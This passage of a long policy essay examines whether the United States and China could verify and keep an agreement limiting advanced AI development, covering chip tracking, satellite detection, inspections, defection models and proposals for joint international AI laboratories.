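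A channel is useful only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk. Chinese leaders have often treated such contacts as a reward for good relations, but the channel matters most when relations are likely to be bad.

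Exchanging test methods could have a slower effect. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, a disagreement that can draw a cautious government into a race, and exchanging methods could narrow it. If American and Chinese testers ran the same test on their own models and found the same alarming behaviour, their governments would have less reason to suspect each other of inventing it. A limit on development is unlikely without some shared estimate of the danger, though such an estimate doesn't guarantee a limit. The reports of the Shenzhen summit don't say whether any exchange has begun, or whether the dialogue due by November took place.

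The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would be there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he said only that China and Russia would be represented in some way, as myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* reported. Any progress there would probably come from the two presidents and not from the G20, because the United States, which chairs the group this year, has asked it not to govern AI.

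### What other states have done together

Other governments have produced many declarations and a few institutions. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the EU and ten countries, not including China, agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models.

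Later summits focused less on catastrophic risks and more on economic benefits and wider access to AI. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it was voluntary and set no limit on AI development. States have found it harder to agree on weapons. At a meeting in Spain, also in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for military AI, but the United States and China did not.

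The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it doesn't cover the military side of the race.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Neither body can make rules, yet the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel might still give governments an account of the evidence that comes from neither the US nor the Chinese government.

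In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it mainly as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. That may attract governments that worry more about being excluded from AI than about superintelligence, but an organisation that spreads AI has no obvious reason to slow its development. The United States is also unlikely to accept rules from a body based in Shanghai while it rejects those of the United Nations.

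Some researchers and politicians look instead to middle powers, countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea that have advanced industries but can't match the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Such a coalition could pool its money and compute to build its own models, or it could bargain with supplies that the two superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. These countries could in principle make access to such supplies conditional on limits that applied to both superpowers, but many of them rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines depend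 on a light source from California.

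## Can each side check that the other is keeping an agreement?

None of the promises about AI that the United States and China have announced since 2024 includes a way to check it. A limit on development would need one, because each side would be slowing down while relying on the other to do the same. Suppose the two countries agree that developers must pass certain safety tests before training a model above a certain size. Each country would declare its data centres and what it runs in them, and the other would try to check whether the declaration was true and complete.

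*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the declared computations took place as described, whether they complied with the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A country can cheat by getting past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. For example, perfect inspection of every declared data centre achieves little if a country can train a forbidden model in an undeclared one.

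Most proposals focus on chips because algorithms and data are easy to hide. Both fit on a small drive, whereas thousands of chips running for months fill a building and draw megawatts of power. Baker and colleagues deal only with computing on that scale, so someone running a few copies of an existing dangerous model could escape most of the checks they describe.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry would work much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). An agency would record each advanced chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies could make chips outside the system. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three firms supply its high-speed memory. If tracking failed, governments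 could halt production at a handful of plants.

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If so, a secret cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, which is far more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

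Smuggling could add to the number. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and had not settled the question by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The company may have done nothing wrong, but officials have spent two years trying to establish where its chips went.

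Chips could also help to report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can defeat this by taking the chip offline, but the registry would at least know that something was wrong when the replies stopped. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that the administration recommended exploring such features in July 2025. Senators were still considering chip-tracking proposals in November 2026, and no international registry exists.

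### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites need no permission from the country below. They find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
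|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Not estimated |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip detection limit is based on that test alone, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But at the same power per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would need only about 2 megawatts, so satellite searches might miss a secret site of that size.

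Electricity records offer a second clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and a secret site could generate its own power. If a government actively hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

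### Finding out what the chips do

Inspectors can enter a declared data centre, count its chips, install cameras and seals, and return at short notice. A government could evade them by delaying entry while its staff moved equipment. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice at this kind of work, so inspections could begin soon after the parties agreed to them. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors can therefore confirm a complete shutdown much more easily than check a rule about what a working data centre may do.

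The chips themselves could supply the missing information. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved software, which could then log the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result, so an inspector could test a model for dangerous knowledge without being able to copy the model. Some AI chips already have versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break them.

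The country that buys the chips also has to trust the country that designed them. In July 2025, about a week after the American recommendation on location features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied having put any in the chip but had no easy way to prove this. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. They expect any new built-in feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

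It might be worthwhile to destroy a few AI chips to check for tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done, or stop it from doing forbidden work. They suggest that inspectors closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or 63 percent for 1,000 devices and 99 percent for 5,000. The sample therefore protects well against a secret training run on thousands of altered chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, which might need only one.

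Harack and colleagues expect quicker progress with monitoring devices outside the chip. A device on a network cable would record a short code, called a fingerprint, of all the data that passed between chips. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data but changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later submit the data itself to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the fingerprints matched, check the data against the rules, and release only the verdict.

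These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so each side could inspect the other's or help to make them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy some within months, but don't know how hard it would be to fit them across whole data centres. Either side could cheat by running an extra cable around a device, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers one method for collecting the evidence, but leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work.

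An inspector can check whether a developer has described its training honestly by re-running samples of the declared work. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on a trusted computer and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. If one interval in 20 is false, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. The inspector can also use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computing and see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

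A cheat could prepare data that looks harmless but teaches the model something forbidden, or hide extra work within the meters' margin of error. With a margin of 5 percent, a cheat could hide the work of 5,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000. The results of repeated calculations also differ slightly even when everybody is honest, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat can exploit. Baker and colleagues list these problems as unsolved.

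### Employees who report violations

Many people have to know about a large secret project, and any of them might report it. An agreement could give employees a confidential line to inspectors, and the other parties could offer asylum to anyone who used it. If each of 300 people has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting a violation, and they decide independently, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will report it within a year. With 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. A government that was secretly violating the agreement would therefore keep the group small, choose loyal members and tell each of them as little as possible. It will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

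Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple and ready to use, but nobody knows how well either would work against a determined state. Most of the technical methods still need to be built or tested against people trying to defeat them. According to Harack and colleagues, states could not have verified compliance with rules about data centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. The reported Shenzhen promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be among the hardest to check.

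### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to keep an agreement alive. Aarne and Petrie model two states that already have an agreement, and give continued cooperation a value of 1. If one state secretly defects, the other races too as soon as it finds out. The model has three more quantities:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a disaster.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in disaster.
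- P(W | D) is the probability that the state that defected first wins, if there is no disaster.

Losing is worth 0, and so is a disaster. Neither state gains by defecting if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, a win is worth 2, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the other side detects a violation quickly, the defector has little head start and perhaps a 50 percent chance of winning. Defection is then worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the state does better to keep the agreement. If detection is slow and the defector's chance rises to 90 percent, defection is worth 1.44 and the agreement fails. Detection can lag, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, provided inspectors find the violation before the defector's chance of winning passes 62.5 percent.

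Aarne and Petrie prefer to assume that a win is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of disaster is at least 10 percent, which moves the threshold to 74 percent. If P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), defection is unattractive however slow detection is, because even a certain win would be worth less than 1 after accounting for that risk. The paper gives the limit as 1/U(W), which is correct only when a win is worth exactly 2. For a win worth 4, the risk would have to exceed 75 percent, whereas the paper's formula gives 25 percent.

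The model's most doubtful number is the zero it assigns to losing, as Aarne and Petrie partly concede. A state would probably rather lose to a human rival than see everyone killed. If losing were worth 0.5, defecting under fast detection would be worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or exactly 1, the same as keeping the agreement.

The same inequality determines whether a leader joins in the first place. If a win is worth 2 and the risk is 20 percent, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 1.28. It will refuse an equal agreement, but the laggard could offer concessions that make cooperation worth more than that.

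Chips that enforce the rules by themselves create another problem in the model. If devices only report what chips do, both sides keep their full computing power, and the discovery of a violation can set off a sudden race. Devices that block forbidden work prevent that. But a state that secretly learned to disable them would race against a rival whose chips were still restricted, so its chance of winning might be closer to 90 percent than to 50.

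In the model, any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, inspectors will often find something ambiguous, such as a warehouse with unusually large chillers. Baker and colleagues suggest milder steps first: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, or a temporary shutdown of the suspicious cluster. Governments need a reliable way to request explanations. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents might serve, but it was not yet operating in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

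### When inspection reveals too much

More inspection can also make an agreement harder to reach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state isn't cheating. But an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and defended, which would help the other side attack it.

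In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A might inspect B. Suppose an agreement saves the two states a combined 10 points compared with an arms race. B could spend 1 point on a secret weapons programme that has a 10 percent chance of success, and success would bring it 40 points. The attempt is therefore worth 3 points to B on average, before counting B's share of the savings, which B loses if the programme succeeds or A discovers the programme.

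If A relies on spies, who have a 10 percent chance of discovering a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, B has only a 19 percent chance of losing its share. Even if B received all 10 points, it would expect to lose only 1.9 by cheating, so it would cheat. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent, B will keep the agreement in return for about 5.5 points, which leaves A with 4.5. But if the inspectors' reports would let A gain 6 points by attacking, A would do better to attack, so B won't let the inspectors in.

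Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which was possible because spies could count them without anyone's permission. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside.

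The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a ban without inspections. It took effect in 1975 and banned biological weapons completely, but gave no one the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, more than a decade after the ban took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected and told them about the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

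Fear of inspectors was one reason the treaty lacked them. Another was that the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, so it had less reason to insist on checks. The theory better fits what happened in 2001, when the United States rejected draft rules for visits to laboratories, saying that they would put its defence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Laboratories can make vaccines and weapons with much the same equipment, just as one data centre can run both permitted and forbidden models.

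The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes resolve the conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads, which revealed little else.

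The INF Treaty was easier to check than a limit on AI would be. It banned a whole class of missiles, so a single banned missile proved a violation, and inspectors visited only sites on an agreed list. American negotiators had first asked for much wider access. They backed away from that request in 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to grant it, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access in the United States. The checks were still imperfect. As Harack and colleagues recall, Secretary of State George Shultz told senators that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

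AI has no equivalent of the neutron reading, and a careless inspection could give away more than a missile count, which doesn't teach a rival how to build missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A list of data centres could also help a rival plan sabotage. This risk need not prevent an agreement, since Baker and colleagues note that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. The neutral data centre described above is meant to do for models what the neutron detector did for missiles. It will be hardest to use where armed forces and intelligence agencies run AI on their own secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from military sites so that inspectors can enter them safely.

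### Limits that wear out

Even a fully verified limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After four years, 6,250 would be enough, and the data center housing them would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. More efficient chips make detection even harder, because the same computing power needs less electricity and cooling.

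Governments could keep lowering the limit on computation for training runs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in about a month and the highest in about 80 years. The lowest threshold leaves a larger margin for progress in algorithms, but a developer could break it at a site that looks like a hospital from above. Enforcing it would also mean monitoring thousands more buildings, many of which belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

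A ban on research into better algorithms would address the cause, but much of that research needs only a few people and a few chips. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting only the experiments that need large amounts of computing power. They doubt that any limit on compute can work indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what others will later be able to build.

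A pause also weakens if countries keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to stop at the current frontier. As each side's stock of chips grows, a secret project can reach that frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's simulation, verified safety research by both sides keeps the agreement workable until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the time to respond would shrink in any pause that left chip factories running. Governments could also slow chip production, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

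## Could rival developers or states build advanced AI together?

Partners in one laboratory could watch the work directly, whereas inspectors have to work out from outside what a data centre is doing. The partners would also have less reason to race each other while the partnership lasted. Such a partnership could take at least four forms. Developers could merge their projects when one of them comes close to success. Rivals could share a laboratory that works only on safety. Several states could build frontier systems together while companies and other states continue separately. Governments could give one international laboratory a monopoly by forbidding every other frontier project.

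### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The best-known plan for a merger is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company promises to assist any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so nobody knows who would hold the model's weights, how the partners would vote or what OpenAI's investors would get.

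OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough, close enough to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. Suppose it gave both Anthropic and itself a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would pass the typical threshold but wouldn't be clearly ahead, so OpenAI could keep competing. The promise applies most clearly when a rival has a long lead and OpenAI has the least to lose by giving up. It does much less to limit a close race, which is usually more dangerous.

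The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. It also requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit parent consents to certain changes, including a change of control, but changes to the Charter aren't on the list. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, argues that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

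In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise. The promise apparently still stands, since the new text doesn't withdraw it and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website two months later, although Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects looser cooperation than the promise describes, with periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

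OpenAI's directors would have some legal freedom to keep the promise, because on safety and security questions they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But the most likely partner, Anthropic, is also OpenAI's fiercest competitor. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that in late 2022 Altman heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to rush out a rival product, and that ChatGPT was released two weeks later. A merger of two leading developers would also need to pass review under American competition law, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

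OpenAI's leaders have since argued against putting the most powerful AI in one place. In September 2026 Altman wrote that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, presents commercial competition as protection against concentrated power. A company that believes this could easily find a reason not to join the leading developer.

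### A shared laboratory for safety

Rivals give up much less if they share only safety research. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to companies' most advanced models. Developers would keep their model weights, and everyone could use the results. The proposal doesn't specify voting rules. They warn that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse access for fear of leaks.

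Rivals can share some kinds of AI safety research more safely than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification methods and common testing protocols as promising areas for cooperation between states such as the United States and China. A device that measures how much computing a data centre does helps both sides without making either side's models more capable. A better way of training models to follow instructions could also make them better at planning a cyberattack, so rivals would have more reason to keep it to themselves.

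Developers already do a little of this together. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of policy disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A joint laboratory would give these separate companies a common staff and budget, which would be harder to abandon after a quarrel. But its researchers could only recommend precautions, which a developer in a hurry could ignore.

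### A "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to mean both shared safety research and laboratories that would build advanced systems. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed the second kind, a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would be open to close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It estimated that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion.

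On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that will be owned by a consortium of states, which other states may join. The laboratory will hire researchers and choose projects. The founders favour open science but have not decided the terms on which others may use the laboratory's models, or how to reconcile openness with plans for start-up companies.

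The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, or about 11,400 processors running continuously. That is less than 0.1 percent of the 20.2 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's count. It would be enough for serious research, including the planned work on models of the physical world, but not for building frontier models.

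These seven states are allies, and none of them leads the race. Their laboratory could make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese models without giving American or Chinese developers any reason to slow down. If it reached the frontier, it would add another competitor, and in the 2013 model more competitors usually make the race more dangerous.

### One laboratory and no others

In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other such projects, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. MAGIC would operate under tight security, and its members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy and his colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban and how they would enforce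 it.

| Design | Members | Who holds the weights | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist | OpenAI and a project ahead of it | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Everyone, in principle |
| AI Safety Project | States, companies and researchers | The developers | Left open | Everyone who uses the research |
| European Future AI Initiative | Seven European states at first | The laboratory, with licences undecided | The laboratory, which the states' consortium owns | Researchers and start-ups, on terms still undecided |
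| MAGIC | States that accept the ban | MAGIC alone | Its member states | Its member states |

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, use Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model for dividing votes and profits. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Countries voted in proportion to their investment, which gave the United States 61 percent of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percent, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. The permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. An American government might accept similar terms for AI because it would begin in charge. China probably wouldn't accept them. In Intelsat's case, the Soviet Union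 set up a competing satellite organisation in 1971.

### Sharing the winnings in advance

Rivals may find it easier to share the gains from AI than to share the work. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how much of its profits a company might give away under the kind of binding clause described earlier. The company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It pays 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

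Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $5 trillion in profit. It gives away none of the first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $4 trillion ($800 billion). The total is $809 billion, or about 16 percent of its profit. The expected cost of signing is low while such profits seem unlikely and rises as they become more likely, so companies have more reason to sign early.

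The clause would do more to spread wealth than to reduce racing. In the earlier example of two teams, a promise to give the loser a third of the prize removed the danger. On this schedule, a company would give away a third of its profits only if those profits exceeded about 19 percent of world output, and most of the money would go to people other than its rival. To reduce racing, a promise would have to take effect at lower profits and pay competitors directly. A competition regulator might regard those payments as a bribe not to compete.

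OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can disappear. The company once limited what its investors could earn, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that this would reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. Any returns above the limit would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the limit and gave the nonprofit a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit will also get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, although its safety committee is supposed to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

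### What held earlier projects together

Three earlier joint projects lasted and one never started.

| Project | Were the partners rivals? | Was the product militarily decisive? | Who could leave with the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | The United States already had it, and Soviet spies had stolen much of it |
| CERN, since 1954 | Mostly allies | No | Anyone, because CERN publishes its results |
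| ITER, since 2006 | Some of them | No | Every member |
| SEMATECH, from 1987 | Yes, in business | No | Every member company |

In June 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet terms required the Americans to give up their monopoly before the controls were working, while Baruch's plan required the Soviets to stop their own programme while that monopoly lasted. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

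Each of CERN's member states has one vote in its governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The members had less to fear from each other because CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires publication. A member that leaves therefore takes no secrets with it, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 without endangering anyone. An AI laboratory couldn't copy this openness if publishing its best model would give every government and every criminal a weapon.

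ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has rivals among its members, which are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Russia has continued to supply parts during its war in Ukraine. Members contribute mainly by making components, so each learns how to build part of the machine and depends on the others for the rest. This arrangement has kept them together but greatly delayed the project. In 2006 they expected to start the reactor in 2016, but the schedule published in 2024 has research beginning in 2034. Members can tolerate the delay and share the technology because nobody expects fusion to disarm a rival.

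SEMATECH was a consortium of 14 American chip companies that feared losing their industry to Japan. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year, with about half coming from the companies and half from the American government. At first it planned to develop manufacturing methods for all its members, but they didn't want to reveal their best techniques to competitors, so it turned to improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. Some members disliked the change, and three had left by the mid-1990s. AI developers could similarly work together on secure chips or tests for deception while each kept its training methods secret.

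Of the four cases, the only plan that failed was the only one that required rivals to share a militarily decisive technology. A joint American and Chinese AGI project would require the same, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

### Partners who steal or leave

A member state of a joint laboratory could copy the model's weights, or its researchers could take the methods home. Designers can reduce the first risk by dividing control of the weights. If seven members each held one digital key, and the laboratory's chips could run the model only with five of the keys, a government that wanted to misuse the model would need the help of four other members. The country that hosts the chips could still try to break their protection, but would have to do so in front of its partners' engineers.

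Divided keys protect a finished model well against theft, but there is no comparable safeguard for the ideas researchers remember. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the American bomb project with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first test. A laboratory can tell each researcher only what the job requires, but then fewer people understand the system well enough to notice if it is dangerous.

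A partner can also leave openly. In 1943 Britain merged most of its atomic work into the American project in return for a promise of cooperation. Although the two countries were close allies, a 1946 American law ended the exchange of information, so Britain built its own bomb, under a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested it in 1952. If China was a year behind the United States when it joined a joint AGI project, and had caught up by the time it left two years later, the project would have made the race between them closer.

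Stafford and Trager's pact limits this problem by giving the laggard only older discoveries, but a laboratory whose members work side by side can't easily hold knowledge back. It could instead discourage members from leaving by having each move, say, 60 percent of its advanced chips into the project, so that a member that left would have to race with the other 40 percent. But the host might then seize everything. The 1946 American report behind the Baruch Plan proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries, so that if a state seized those on its own soil, others would have plants too. Spreading the chips in the same way is probably the best safeguard available for AI, but it works only while compute matters more than know-how.

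### Whose values, and how quickly?

Members would have to agree on what the system should refuse to do and how it should answer political questions. A Chinese official might want it to avoid criticism of the Communist Party, and an American official might call that censorship. The laboratory could train one model and let each country adapt its own version, with common rules only for dangers such as biological weapons. That would settle most quarrels about speech, but not the question of who commands the system if it becomes powerful enough to decide a war. Weighted votes like Intelsat's can divide costs and profits, but they offer little protection against a member that controls the building and ignores the vote, or against a few governments that use their shared power over everyone else.

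Voting also takes time, and ITER's delays are a discouraging example. An AI laboratory could avoid some of these delays if members paid in cash and let a director buy what the project needed, but it would still need a rule for halting training runs. If any one of seven members could halt a run, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of objecting to a safe one, they would stop 52 percent of safe runs. If a halt required three objections, they would stop about 3 percent.

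The second rule, which requires three objections, stops fewer dangerous runs. If each member has an even chance of recognising a dangerous run, a single veto stops 99 percent of them and the three-objection rule stops 77 percent. The laboratory could use the single veto for a short delay and require three objections for a long one. This is a reasonable way to deal with slowness inside the project, provided no outside competitor is about to overtake it.

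### The race outside the project

A laboratory's slow, careful work does little good if somebody else builds the dangerous system first. One proposal is to attract outsiders to a joint project with cheap access, a share of the profits and a vote. This worked for the satellite organization Intelsat, which eventually had more than 100 members, while its Soviet competitor stayed small. But countries could join Intelsat without giving up much. A state that expects AI to determine who dominates the world may prefer a small chance of winning alone to a minor share in an American project.

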